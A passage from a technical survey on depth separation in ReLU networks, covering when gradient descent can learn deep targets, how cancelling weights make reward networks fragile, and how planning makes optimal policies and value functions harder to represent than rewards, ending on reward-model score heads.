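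The theorem implies that a network with four hidden layers of 100 units has a gradient of exactly zero with probability at least 99 per cent once there are 43 rounds. The last gaps are then about 3·10⁻²¹ wide, too narrow for double-precision numbers to resolve, so the bound does not describe a practical training run. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, would move away from the starting point, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that it would still be very unlikely to beat guessing because the loss is flat almost everywhere.

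Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's experiments show a similar effect at a realistic scale. They trained networks on 50,000 examples from a two-dimensional fractal with five rounds, using a million steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the rounds, deeper networks used their parameters more efficiently, and a wide enough network with four hidden layers made almost no errors. As more negative examples came from the later rounds, the accuracy of the best such network fell sharply. The Sierpinski triangle was an exception, since wide networks learned it whichever rounds the negative examples came from. They suspect it was easy because it has few pieces, 243 after five rounds compared with 1,024 for the two-dimensional fractal.

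"Is Deeper Better Only When Shallow Is Good?" (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) conjectures that gradient methods fail on any distribution on which shallow networks cannot do better than guessing, but proves this only for the one-dimensional fractal case.

### Why deep learning can depend on shallow approximation

Two years later, *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of the conjecture for a much larger class of targets. The target f takes the values 1 and −1, and the loss of a network g is the average of max(0, 1 − f(x)g(x)). A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1. Weakly approximating a sequence of targets is a very low bar, because a class of networks only has to get the loss below 1 by at least 1/p(n) for some polynomial p, where n indexes the difficulty of the target.

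The theorem assumes the following:

- The inputs are uniform on the cube [0, 1]^d, and d stays fixed as n grows.
- No ReLU network with two hidden layers of width up to 2d·α(n)^d has a loss below 1 − 1/α(n), where α grows faster than any polynomial.
- The model has polynomially many weights. Near its initial weights, its output changes at a rate of at most L as the weights change. Its derivative with respect to each weight is at most L in size and, as a function of x, has slope at most L.
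- Each step uses the exact gradient, averaged over the whole distribution.

Under these assumptions, polynomially many steps of polynomial size lower the loss by at most a polynomial divided by α(n), which is practically nothing. This holds even if the model is deep enough to represent the target exactly.

While the outputs stay between −1 and 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight θᵢ is minus the average of f(x)·∂g/∂θᵢ(x), so it can be large only if the target f correlates with ∂g/∂θᵢ. But ∂g/∂θᵢ has bounded slope, so a network with two hidden layers of the stated width can approximate it. If ∂g/∂θᵢ correlated noticeably with f, a scaled copy of that shallow network would have a loss noticeably below 1, which the assumptions exclude. Every entry of the gradient is therefore tiny, so the weights hardly move and the same argument applies at the next step.

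Telgarsky's sawtooth gives a target f that alternates between 1 and −1 on stripes of width s = 2^(−n) along one input. If a function h has slope at most L, its values at corresponding points of neighbouring stripes differ by at most Ls, so the average of f·h is at most Ls/2. For n = 30, that is less than L divided by two billion. A network with about n layers can represent the stripes, but gradient descent from a standard initialisation cannot find that network.

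Malach and colleagues point out that such targets are unlearnable because they are steep. The theorem therefore does not rule out learning the worst-margin objective, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Even the average margin correlates with the worst one, so a weighted sum is already a useful first approximation.

The theorem also leaves out much of ordinary practice, including ReLU models and stochastic gradient descent. ReLU models violate its smoothness condition, although Malach and colleagues expect that they could extend the proof to them. Extending it to stochastic gradient descent would be hard, because Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that a suitably designed network trained on one example per step can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. A proof that such training fails would therefore have to rely on unproven assumptions from cryptography.

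### Objectives hidden from averages

A network with one hidden layer can represent objectives that gradient descent is unlikely to find. Malach and colleagues study statistical-query algorithms, which get information about the data only by choosing a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receiving its average to within a tolerance τ. Gradient descent on the exact gradient is one of these algorithms if it tolerates small errors. They prove that a statistical-query algorithm can efficiently do better than guessing on a class of targets if and only if weighted sums of polynomially many fixed features can weakly approximate the whole class.

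One hidden layer of polynomial width can represent any parity, a rule that labels a list of n random bits by whether a particular subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. Finding an unknown subset is hard for an algorithm that can only query averages over the data, each accurate to within a tolerance τ. Different parities are uncorrelated, so for any query, at most 1/τ² of them give an answer that differs by more than τ from the answer for random labels. With 40 bits there are 1.1 trillion parities, and at a tolerance of 0.001 each query rules out at most a million, so the algorithm may need more than a million queries. With 60 bits it may need more than a trillion. Solving linear equations would reveal the subset from little more than n error-free examples, but that method uses individual examples rather than averages.

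This also affects the rule that accepts a plan when the number of pairs with both sensors failed is even. A network with two hidden layers of modest width can compute this rule. But if the learner does not know which pairs count, no statistical-query algorithm can efficiently do better than guessing, whatever network it trains.

### Cases where the deeper network learns

These failures all concern targets that a simpler class cannot even weakly approximate. For some other targets, a network with one hidden layer can do better than guessing but cannot become accurate, and a deeper network can start from that rough approximation and improve on it.

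*Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (Safran and Lee, 2021) gave the first proof that gradient descent can exploit such an advantage. The target function is 1 if the input lies within a distance λ of the origin and 0 otherwise, with λ between 1 and 2. A safety rule that accepts an outcome whenever its overall deviation from normal is below a limit would have this form. The stronger network has one hidden layer of smooth, S-shaped units and clips its output to between 0 and 1. Clipping a value t this way equals σ(t) − σ(t − 1), where σ is the ReLU, so it acts like a second hidden layer of two ReLUs.

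Clipping makes the target much easier to approximate. As in Eldan and Shamir's construction, one hidden layer can approximate the sum of the squared inputs, so it can also approximate K(λ² − x₁² − … − x_d²). For large K, this exceeds 1 almost everywhere inside the ball and is negative outside it, so the clipped value is almost always correct. Without clipping, the hidden layer has to produce the flat regions and the sudden drop itself.

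Safran and Lee keep the random hidden layer fixed and train only the output weights. For suitable radially symmetric distributions, gradient descent reaches any desired error ε with a width, sample and running time polynomial in d and 1/ε. A network with one hidden layer and no clipping does much worse on two of these distributions:

- On a distribution that often produces very large inputs, no algorithm that returns such a network can reach a squared error below a constant times d^(−4) without taking exponential time.
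- On sums of two random unit vectors, standard gradient descent can reach an error ε below 1/400 only in time exponential in roughly the smaller of 1/√ε and d.

The guarantee is far from practical because it requires a width of at least 12,000⁴, about 2·10¹⁶ units, and a sample that grows with the cube of the width. Safran and Lee did not try to reduce the constants.

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, showed how a network with two hidden layers can discover a useful intermediate quantity on its own. Their inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, and one of their targets is, up to a constant,

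f(x) = σ( (2/√d)·(‖x_S‖² − d/2) ),

where x_S is the part of the input that lies in an unknown subspace S of half the dimension. The score rises once that part accounts for more than half of the squared length.

The first hidden layer stays at its random initial weights throughout training. A single gradient step changes the second layer's weights. Because the network initially outputs 0, this step moves them in proportion to the correlation between the target and the first layer's outputs. Every unit in the second layer then depends on the input through the same number, which is nearly proportional to ‖x_S‖² − d/2. The last stage trains the output weights, which only have to fit a function of that number.

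A network with one hidden layer can match the result only if its width or its largest weight grows faster than any polynomial in d. Gradient descent with a stable step size would need a superpolynomial number of steps to produce weights that large.

Here too, the asymptotic statement obscures how large the numbers must be. The guaranteed error contains the terms d⁴/n and d^(−1/6), where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of examples. The best constant guess has an error of about 0.68. If the constants are near 1, reducing d^(−1/6) to 0.1 takes a million inputs, and keeping d⁴/n small then takes more than 10²⁴ examples. At the guaranteed error, the lower bound for one hidden layer is d raised to a power proportional to d^(1/12), which stays below 2 until d reaches 4,096.

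The general version covers targets g(q(x)), where q is a quadratic function of the inputs. It also depends on a signal in the first gradient, so the average slope of g under a normal distribution must not be zero. This excludes g(q) = |q|, for example, because its positive and negative slopes cancel. When the condition holds, Nichani and colleagues show that training needs about d⁴ examples, or about d² with a suitable activation function. Methods with fixed features need about d^(2p) examples if g is a polynomial of degree p.

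### Measuring depth by weight size

All these comparisons limit the width of the shallower network, but an engineer might make the hidden layer wider, since modern networks often have more weights than training examples. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows any width and considers the size of the weights instead. It measures a function by the smallest sum of squared weights, up to a constant factor, with which a network of a given depth can compute it. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on squared weights, amounts to penalising this measure.

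The penalty on a single ReLU term v·σ(w·x) is (v² + ‖w‖²)/2. Multiplying w by a positive number and dividing v by the same number does not change the function, so the term can be rescaled until |v| = ‖w‖, which gives the smallest penalty, |v|·‖w‖. A term with v = 1 and ‖w‖ = 100 has a penalty of 5,000.5 before rescaling and 100 after.

Small weights can replace small width because a random sample of a network's units can approximate the whole network. If a function has cost R with one hidden layer of any width, choosing units at random in proportion to their contribution gives a network with slightly more than 3R²/ε² units and a root-mean-square error of at most ε. For R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 30,000 units. A target that needs exponential width must therefore have exponential cost. Two hidden layers can approximate the family from Daniely's 2017 separation at polynomial cost, but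 one hidden layer needs a cost of 2 to the power of order d log d, even for constant accuracy.

Parkinson and colleagues use this to show how much data a learner needs. Suppose the learner returns a network with one hidden layer that optimally balances fit against weight norm. A network of this depth can always fit m examples exactly with a norm that grows only mildly with m, so the learner does not return a network with a larger norm. With fewer than exponentially many examples, that norm is too small to approximate the target. With two hidden layers, a small-norm network close to the target exists, and standard bounds guarantee that polynomially many examples are enough to learn it.

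They also prove that if the learner can learn a target from polynomially many examples with one hidden layer, it can also do so with two, though the second layer may raise the number of examples by a polynomial factor. Their learner is idealised, because it always finds the optimal balance, which gradient descent might not do.

### Large terms that cancel

Small weights also matter after training, because errors in large weights can overwhelm a small output. The exact formulas for the maximum show how. *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* gives one for five inputs, with seven kinds of terms. For each kind, we assign the five inputs to the letters a to e in every possible order and average the results. The maximum is the sum of the seven averages, each multiplied by its weight in the table.

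| Weight | Term to average | Contribution if every input is t > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2a | −2t |
| 1 | max(2a, a + max(b, c)) | 2t |
| ½ | max(2a, max(b, c) + max(d, e)) | t |
| 1 | max(a + max(a, b), a + max(c, d)) | 2t |
| 1 | max(a + max(a, b), max(a, c) + max(d, e)) | 2t |
| −1 | max(a + max(a, b), max(b, c) + max(d, e)) | −2t |
| −1 | max(a + max(b, c), max(a, b) + max(d, e)) | −2t |

If every input is t, the positive contributions add up to 7t and the negative ones to −6t, which leaves the correct answer, t. If each of the seven weights is wrong by a fraction δ, the output can be wrong by up to 13δt. The tournament, which computes the maximum of five numbers with three hidden layers, has no such cancellation. When all inputs equal t, a fractional error of δ in the output weights of each stage changes the result by only about 3δt.

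An error in a single weight can be enough to reverse a safety judgement. Suppose that the first weight is −0.999 instead of −1. The network then outputs the maximum plus 0.002 times the average input. With the signs flipped, it scores an outcome as

min(x) + 0.002·mean(x).

An outcome with margins (−1, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000) violates a requirement but scores about 0.60, while an outcome with all five margins at 0.5 scores 0.501. An error of one part in a thousand would therefore lead an optimiser to select the outcome that violates the requirement.

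The error grows in proportion to the size of the inputs. Take a network with two hidden layers and no added constants, f(x) = w₃·σ(W₂σ(W₁x)), and let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. If each of the three sets of weights changes by at most a fraction δ of its norm, the output therefore changes by at most

[(1 + δ)³ − 1]·‖w₃‖·‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖·‖x‖,

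or about 3δ times the product of the norms. The maximum itself never changes faster than its inputs, but a formula that relies on cancellation can have a large product of norms.

Ordinary training does not inherently favor the less fragile formula. Wang and Basu, who found the identity by solving 20 linear equations in 131 unknowns, also give a shorter one with five kinds of terms. When all inputs equal t, its contributions are 10t and −9t, so it involves more cancellation than the longer one. Subtracting one identity from the other gives a combination of terms that is zero for every input. A wide enough network could include a million copies of that combination and have far larger weights, yet still compute the maximum with the same training loss. Only a penalty on the weights or the path that training takes can keep them small.

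### Objectives that weights approach without reaching

For some objectives, large weights are unavoidable at a given width. Lindsey (2026), in *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Network Function Spaces*, gives an example with two inputs, three units in the first hidden layer and two in the second. The first layer computes

u₁ = σ(x₁), u₂ = σ(x₂), u₃ = σ(x₁ + x₂).

With g = u₁ + u₂ − u₃, the whole network is

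f_M(x) = σ(Mg − 4u₁ + u₂ + 2u₃) − σ(Mg − 2u₁ + 4u₂).

The quantity g is zero when both inputs have the same sign, and equals the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂| when their signs differ. As M grows, both units in the second layer become large where the signs differ, but subtracting one from the other cancels the term Mg. The functions f_M converge to a piecewise-linear limit, and Lindsey proves that no network with these widths computes that limit.

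When both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and M is at least 4, the largest error is 4/M, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −2/M. Reducing it to 0.001 therefore requires M = 4,000. With that M, the two units output 3,996 and 3,998 at the point (1, −1) to produce the correct answer, −2. A 0.1 per cent error in one output weight then changes the answer by about 4.

A designer using this sequence has to choose M to balance the two errors. If an output weight has a fractional error δ, the sum of the two errors is at most about 4/M + δM. This bound is smallest at M = 2/√δ, where it equals 4√δ. With weights accurate to one part in a million, the bound is smallest at M = 2,000, where it equals 0.004.

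If the true reward were Lindsey's limit, no setting of the weights at these widths would minimise the largest error on the square, because another setting could always make it smaller. Any sequence of networks that converged to the reward would have weights that grew without bound. Weight decay would stop that growth but leave a permanent error. The limit is piecewise linear, so a wide enough network with two hidden layers could compute it exactly and avoid the problem.

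The example disproves a conjecture by Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender that a uniform limit of ReLU networks of a fixed size is always a network of that size. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, found the example in a search that Lindsey directed, and she checked the proof. The conjecture is true for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Petersen and colleagues proved this case on bounded cubes, and Lindsey extends it to all inputs with a suitably weighted measure of error.

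Lindsey also identifies how such limits arise in general. After rescaling, the outputs of the last hidden layer become nearly redundant, meaning that some weighted sum of them is close to zero, and growing output weights magnify what remains. She studies which functions networks can approach, but does not analyse whether gradient descent follows such a path.

### Copying a deep network

Distillation experiments also test whether training finds a network that exists. In distillation, a small network, called the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger network instead of the original labels. In 2014, Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana used this method to train students with one hidden layer to recognise speech sounds in the TIMIT collection of recordings. Students that copied deep networks made fewer errors than shallow networks of similar size trained on the labels.

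Better weights for the shallow networks therefore existed, but training on the labels had not found them. A teacher's outputs carry more information than a label because they also show how plausible each wrong answer is.

The approach worked less well for images. In 2017, Gregor Urban, Caruana and colleagues trained students on CIFAR-10 and found that the students needed several convolutional layers to come close to a deep convolutional teacher, although they did not need to be as deep as the teacher. The error rates alone do not show whether the shallower students had no weights that would match the teacher or whether training failed to find them.

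## When the reward is simple and the policy is not

A reward model scores one step at a time, but a good policy has to account for what may follow. Suppose the delivery robot is about to enter a narrow passage. All its safety margins may be comfortable at the entrance, but whether it should go in depends on whether it can get out again. A network that computes the worst margin exactly does not compute this. That requires planning, and a policy network has to produce the result of the planning in a single pass.

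Let f(s, a) be the situation that follows when the agent takes action a in situation s, and suppose for simplicity that chance plays no part. The optimal Q-function gives the total discounted reward of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q*(f(s, a), a′).

The optimal policy picks the action with the largest Q*, and the optimal value V*(s) is that largest number. Each substitution of the Bellman equation into itself adds a step of planning, which composes the previous function with f and takes a maximum. Composition also multiplied the pieces of Telgarsky's sawtooth, so a simple r and a simple f can produce a very complicated Q*.

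### Planning multiplies the pieces

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a single input. The situation s is a number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. With H = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter, the next situation is

f(s, 0) = 2s mod 1,

f(s, 1) = (2s + 2^(−H)) mod 1,

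where "mod 1" drops the whole-number part. A step earns 1 if s is at least ½ and 0 otherwise, minus a small charge for action 1. For either action, f has at most three linear pieces.

In binary, doubling s moves every digit one place to the left. The reward is the first digit, so the agent earns it whenever a 1 reaches the front. Action 1 adds 1 to the H-th digit of the next situation. For H = 4 and s = 0.10110, action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 to 0.0111, and the extra 1 earns its reward four steps from now. If the digit is already 1, the addition turns it into 0 and carries a 1 to the left, which the charge makes unprofitable. The optimal policy therefore takes action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of s is 0. As s goes from 0 to 1, both that digit and the policy alternate over 2^(H+1) intervals.

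For γ = 0.98, H is 50 and the optimal policy has about 2.3 quadrillion pieces. A one-input network with two hidden layers of w units each has at most (w + 1)² linear pieces, and the preferred action can change at most once inside each piece, so each layer would need about 33.5 million units to match the optimal policy exactly. Dong and colleagues prove that any piecewise-linear policy that earns at least 92 per cent of the best total reward also needs a number of pieces exponential in H. The value function is a fractal with no straight pieces, so no ReLU network of any depth can represent it exactly. A modified version with continuous dynamics has the same properties, so the jumps in f are not the cause.

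The difficulty depends on how the network receives s. If each binary digit of s were a separate input, the policy would depend on only one of them and would need no hidden layer. Similarly, the worst of two margins became linear once |x₁ − x₂| was among the features.

The agent can also use a smaller network if it plans before each action. Suppose it knows f and r, tries every sequence of k actions, and uses a stored Q-function only to evaluate the state where each sequence ends. In this example, a Q-function with 2^(H−k+1) pieces is then enough for optimal behaviour, so each extra step of lookahead halves the number of pieces the network has to represent. But it also doubles the number of sequences to try, unless a more efficient search can skip some.

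Dong and colleagues tested whether such cases arise without careful design by generating random dynamics with at most four pieces, a horizon of 10 steps and the reward r = s. With fully random dynamics, 8.6 per cent of 1,000 environments had an optimal policy with more than 100 pieces. With a generator that favoured stronger fluctuations, 68.7 per cent had one with more than 1,000 pieces.

DQN learns a Q-function and takes the action with the highest Q-value. It was tested on an environment whose optimal policy has 765 pieces and whose optimal Q-function has about 40,000. Even with 16,384 hidden units and a million trajectories, DQN did not come close to the best reward. Adding three steps of lookahead with a learned model of the dynamics brought the reward close to the best.

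A network with one hidden layer of 16,384 units could have represented the optimal policy, but DQN did not find it. To choose the right action everywhere, the difference between the two actions' scores only has to change sign in the right 764 places, and one hidden layer of fewer than 1,000 units can do that. Dong and colleagues attribute DQN's failure to a limit on what the network can represent. That limit applies to the Q-function, which needs more than the 16,385 pieces the larger network can produce, but not to the policy. DQN probably missed the policy because it is trained to fit the much more complicated Q-function.

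### Circuits and a majority vote

Counting pieces works poorly beyond one input, so later papers measure complexity with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit computes with zeros and ones. Its gates are AND, OR and NOT, its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Four classes of problems matter here:

- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, with AND and OR gates that accept any number of inputs.
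- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

Each class contains the one before it. Computer scientists have proved that AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰, and they believe but have not proved that the other classes differ too. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. The definition of P-complete is similar, with P in place of NP.

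*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) uses these classes to compare the reward with the value function. Its environment has n switches, a target pattern for them, and a counter that points at one switch at a time. Action 1 flips the current switch, and action 0 advances the counter. Once the counter has reached the end and all the switches match the target, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. Circuits in AC⁰ can compute both the reward and the transitions, because computing the reward only requires checking for a match and each action changes only one switch or the counter.

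The value requires counting. With n = 7, an episode lasts 15 steps and the counter needs 7 moves to reach the end. If m switches are wrong, the agent also needs m flips, which leaves

V* = 15 − 7 − m = 8 − m

steps in which it earns the reward. Anyone who knows V* therefore knows m, and the leading binary digit of m is 1 exactly when at least four of the seven switches are wrong. So a circuit for V* would also compute a majority vote, and Razborov and Smolensky showed in the 1980s that no AC⁰ circuit can do this for general n. Zhu and colleagues extend the result to environments in which flips work only under a randomly drawn condition, and show that nearly all of these have a hard value function as well.

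This lower bound barely constrains neural networks, because AND and OR gates are bad at counting, while a neural unit starts by adding up its inputs. Two ReLUs compute the majority vote over seven switches as σ(m − 3) − σ(m − 4). V* is even easier to compute and needs no hidden layer on the starting states used in the proof, because each switch is 0 or 1 and m is therefore a weighted sum of the switches plus a constant. The optimal policy is also simple, since it flips the current switch if that switch is wrong and otherwise moves on.

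Zhu and colleagues do not answer this objection. They defend circuits as a measure that applies to any function a computer can store, and use experiments to link circuits to neural networks. In five simulated robot environments, they trained small networks, with one to three hidden layers of 16 to 128 units, to reproduce the transitions, the reward and a learned Q-function. The relative error was consistently largest for the Q-function.

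The experiments support the claim that the Q-function is harder to learn than the transitions at these sizes, but not that learning it requires a deep network. In the main experiment, the networks copied a Q-function from a critic with two hidden layers of 256 units, so a shallow network could represent it. The transitions may also look easier than they are, because a robot's position changes little in one time step and a network can do well by mostly copying its input.

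### A policy that would have to solve a puzzle

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, make the same objection to the majority construction and replace it with one whose optimal policy is harder for neural networks to represent. The new construction builds on 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "u₁ or not u₂ or u₃", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

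In their environment, the situation consists of a formula with n clauses, a current assignment of its n variables, and a step counter. An episode runs as follows:

1. The agent first decides whether to try or to give up. Giving up earns 0.5 at the end of the episode.
2. If it tries, it sets the variables one after another.
3. At the end it earns 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not.

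The reward is easy because it only checks a finished assignment. If a, b and c are the values of the three terms in a clause, each 0 or 1, the clause has the value

σ(a + b + c) − σ(a + b + c − 1),

which is 1 if at least one term is true. With C₁, …, Cₙ for the values of the clauses, the formula has the value σ(C₁ + … + Cₙ − n + 1), which is 1 only if every clause is true. These are two hidden layers. A fixed number of further layers looks up the variables and reads the counter, and the transitions are no harder.

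The optimal first action is to try when the formula is satisfiable and to give up when it is not. A network that computes the optimal policy would therefore decide 3-SAT, without being able to check the assignments one by one. With 50 variables, there are more than 10¹⁵ assignments. Feng and Zhong prove that computing the optimal policy is NP-complete, and that computing the optimal value is too.

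If TC⁰ ≠ NP, as Feng and Zhong assume, then no ReLU network with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and O(log n)-bit numbers can compute the optimal policy. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can simulate any such network, so if one of these networks solved 3-SAT, all of NP would lie in TC⁰. The result also covers transformers, the architecture behind most language models, if they have a fixed number of layers and produce the answer in a single pass.

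The theorem does not cover networks whose depth grows with n. Ruling out every network of polynomial size requires the stronger assumption that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-size circuits of any depth, which most computer scientists also believe. Because the weights may differ for each n, both assumptions must hold even if a different circuit can be designed for each n.

The result concerns the worst case, so a shallow policy could still choose correctly on nearly all the formulas it is given. The difficulty comes from the problem rather than the network. In the binary-digit example, a few steps of lookahead made up for a weak Q-function. Here, an agent that knows the reward and the transitions perfectly still has to solve 3-SAT, and no known algorithm does that quickly in every case.

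In a second construction by Feng and Zhong, the best policy is simple but its value is hard to compute. The situation contains a Boolean circuit, and each action evaluates one of its gates. The agent earns a reward once the output gate has the value 1. The best policy is to evaluate any gate whose inputs are ready, which an actor with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent. But computing the value at the start requires determining whether the circuit will output 1, which is P-complete. If TC⁰ ≠ P, no critic of that kind can represent the value.

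The table shows what a ReLU network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent in each of the four constructions.

| Construction | Reward and transitions | Optimal policy | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits (Dong and colleagues) | yes, apart from jumps | no | no |
| Majority vote (Zhu and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes |
| 3-SAT (Feng and Zhong) | yes | no, if TC⁰ ≠ NP | no, if TC⁰ ≠ NP |
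| Circuit evaluation (Feng and Zhong) | yes | yes | no, if TC⁰ ≠ P |

Part of this order holds in general. With polynomially many actions, comparing their optimal Q-values is enough to find the best one, so the policy is never much harder to represent than Q*. But the reward and transitions are not always easier to represent than the policy. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, however complicated the transitions are. Feng and Zhong consider such cases atypical. When they fitted networks in four simulated robot environments, the error was largest for the value, smaller for the policy, and smallest for the reward and transitions, as expected.

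### Good policies can be simpler than optimal ones

Very simple policies have long done well in simulated locomotion, where shallow policies are most common. In 2017, Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues trained linear policies on standard walking and running tasks and got results competitive with those of neural networks. A linear policy has no hidden layer, so each motor command is a weighted sum of the measured joint positions and speeds. A year later, Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht trained linear policies by random search, which perturbs the weights and moves them towards the perturbations that produced higher reward. Random search matched the data efficiency of the best methods of the time.

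Both teams also found weaknesses in the benchmarks. Rajeswaran and colleagues reported that the usual training, which starts every episode from almost the same position, produced policies that worked only near one path of movement. More varied starting positions produced policies that worked in more situations. Mania and colleagues repeated their runs with hundreds of random seeds and found that performance varied greatly. So a linear policy can score highly on these tasks, but the tasks were undemanding.

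A high score also does not imply that the optimal policy is simple. The robot needs only one good way of running, and many gaits may earn nearly the same reward, so a simple gait may score well even if the best one is complex. In the binary-digit example, by contrast, even 92 per cent of the best reward required exponentially many pieces.

Dong and colleagues looked for a realistic environment in which the optimal Q-function is too complex for a large network, and found none. Their search included a humanoid that has to reach given goals, a robot hand that turns a cube, a robot arm that reaches for, pushes and places objects, and goal-reaching tasks that researchers often use to test how well agents adapt to new tasks. With enough data, SAC, a standard actor-critic algorithm, found networks that performed as well as any known method. Lookahead helped SAC learn from less data, but the advantage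 disappeared by the end of training. They concluded that networks may well have enough capacity for such tasks, and that the size of a network's weights could be a better measure of difficulty than its width.

*Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites research suggesting that, in practice, depth adds far less expressive power to trained networks than the theoretical maximum.

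### Reinforcement learning with up to a thousand layers

More recent experiments show large gains from depth on harder tasks. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained simulated robots to reach goals that change between episodes. The tasks included an arm that pushes objects, a four-legged "ant" in mazes, and a humanoid that must walk to a target or get past a wall. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends near its goal. The equivalent reward is about as simple as possible, 1 for each step near the goal and 0 for every other step.

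The agents do not learn from that reward directly. Their algorithm, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains a critic c(s, a, g) to recognise which situation g the robot reached later in the same run, among candidates g₁, …, g_K that mostly come from other runs. It adjusts the critic to increase

exp(c(s, a, g)) / [exp(c(s, a, g₁)) + … + exp(c(s, a, g_K))],

which for two candidates is the Bradley–Terry formula. The actor then learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly for the goal it has been given.

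Networks this deep are hard to train, so Wang and colleagues grouped the layers into blocks of four and added each block's input to its output, which lets gradients pass through more easily. They also normalised the values inside each layer and replaced the ReLU with Swish, a similar but smooth function, so the theorems on piecewise-linear functions do not apply exactly.

The baseline network had four hidden layers, already more than the policies in common software libraries. Networks with up to 64 layers scored 2 to 5 times as high as the baseline on the arm tasks, more than 20 times as high in the long ant mazes, and more than 50 times as high on humanoid tasks. The largest ratios can mislead, because the baseline score is very low when a robot hardly ever reaches its goal.

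Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily. The jump came at 8 layers in one large ant maze and at 64 in a maze where the humanoid has to get round a wall. Behaviour also changed with depth. The humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target with 4 layers, and walked there upright with 16. In the maze with the wall, it still collapsed with 64 layers but learned to vault over it with 256. Wang and colleagues report further jumps at depths of up to 1,024 layers.

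Extra width did not match the gains from extra depth. In all three environments used for the comparison, 8 layers of 256 units beat 4 layers of up to 2,048 units. Adding depth also requires fewer weights, because their number grows in proportion to the depth but with the square of the width. A network with 4 layers of 2,048 units has about 35 million weights, while one with 32 layers of 256 units has about 2 million. The advantage of depth was greatest for the humanoid (268 inputs) and smaller for the ant (29) and the arm (17).

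Depth did not help everywhere. In earlier studies with other algorithms, adding layers helped little or made results worse, and enlarging the actor hurt performance. In the humanoid mazes, SAC learned faster at first, and the deep contrastive networks only matched it eventually. The benefit also depended on which network was deeper. A deeper critic helped more on the arm task, a deeper actor helped more in the ant maze, and the humanoid needed both. If a harder value function were the only reason for the gains, deepening the critic should have helped most in every task.

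These results leave open whether a shallow network can represent the better policies, because every score also depends on how well the network was trained. A deeper network may simply be easier to train with this algorithm. Wang and colleagues found, for example, that larger batches of data barely helped networks with 4 layers but did help deeper ones. An agent that moves better also reaches new places and collects better data, which can turn a small advantage into a large one. One way to separate these explanations would be to train a wide network with two hidden layers to copy the 256-layer policy (distillation) and see whether the copy still gets over the wall.

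## Score heads on language models

The usual reward model for a language model has the form r(x, y) = g(φ(x, y)), where φ is a deep transformer that produces the features and g is a thin score head. Such a model can fail to match people's preferences for three reasons. The features may not encode the difference between two responses, so no head can score them differently. The features may encode it in a form the head cannot use. Or the preferences may not fit any assignment of one number to each response.

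A deeper head helps only when the features contain the needed information in a form that a linear head cannot use. Suppose feature a is 1 if the response includes the answer in English and 0 otherwise, feature b is the same for French, and the user wants the answer in exactly one of the two languages. Any linear head satisfies r(1, 0) + r(0, 1) = r(1, 1) + r(0, 0), so it cannot score both single-language responses above the other two. A head with one hidden layer of two ReLUs can do so by computing σ(a + b) − 2σ(a + b − 1), where σ is the ReLU.

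### Embedding loss and agreement cost

Dong, Yu and Poupart split a reward model's loss into a part that comes from the features and a part that comes from the scores. For a fixed prompt, let p(y, y′) be the probability that an annotator, chosen at random, prefers y to y′. If the features merge some responses, the best available prediction is p_φ(y, y′), the average of p over all pairs with the same features as y and y′. Let q(y, y′) be the probability that the Bradley–Terry model computes from the scores. If L* is the loss of a predictor that knows p exactly, then

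L(r) − L* = average of KL(p ‖ p_φ) + average of KL(p_φ ‖ q).

For two probabilities p and q, KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero only if p = q. Dong and colleagues call the first average the embedding loss and the second the agreement cost. The equation is exact because q has the same value for all pairs that the features merge.

Some of a reward model's disagreement with the preferences may come from a head that is too simple. Any disagreement that would remain with the best possible head comes from the preferences themselves, because no set of scores can fit them all.

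### Three responses in a cycle

Their example has one prompt and three responses, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The preferences are

p(y₁, y₂) = p(y₂, y₃) = p(y₃, y₁) = 2/3.

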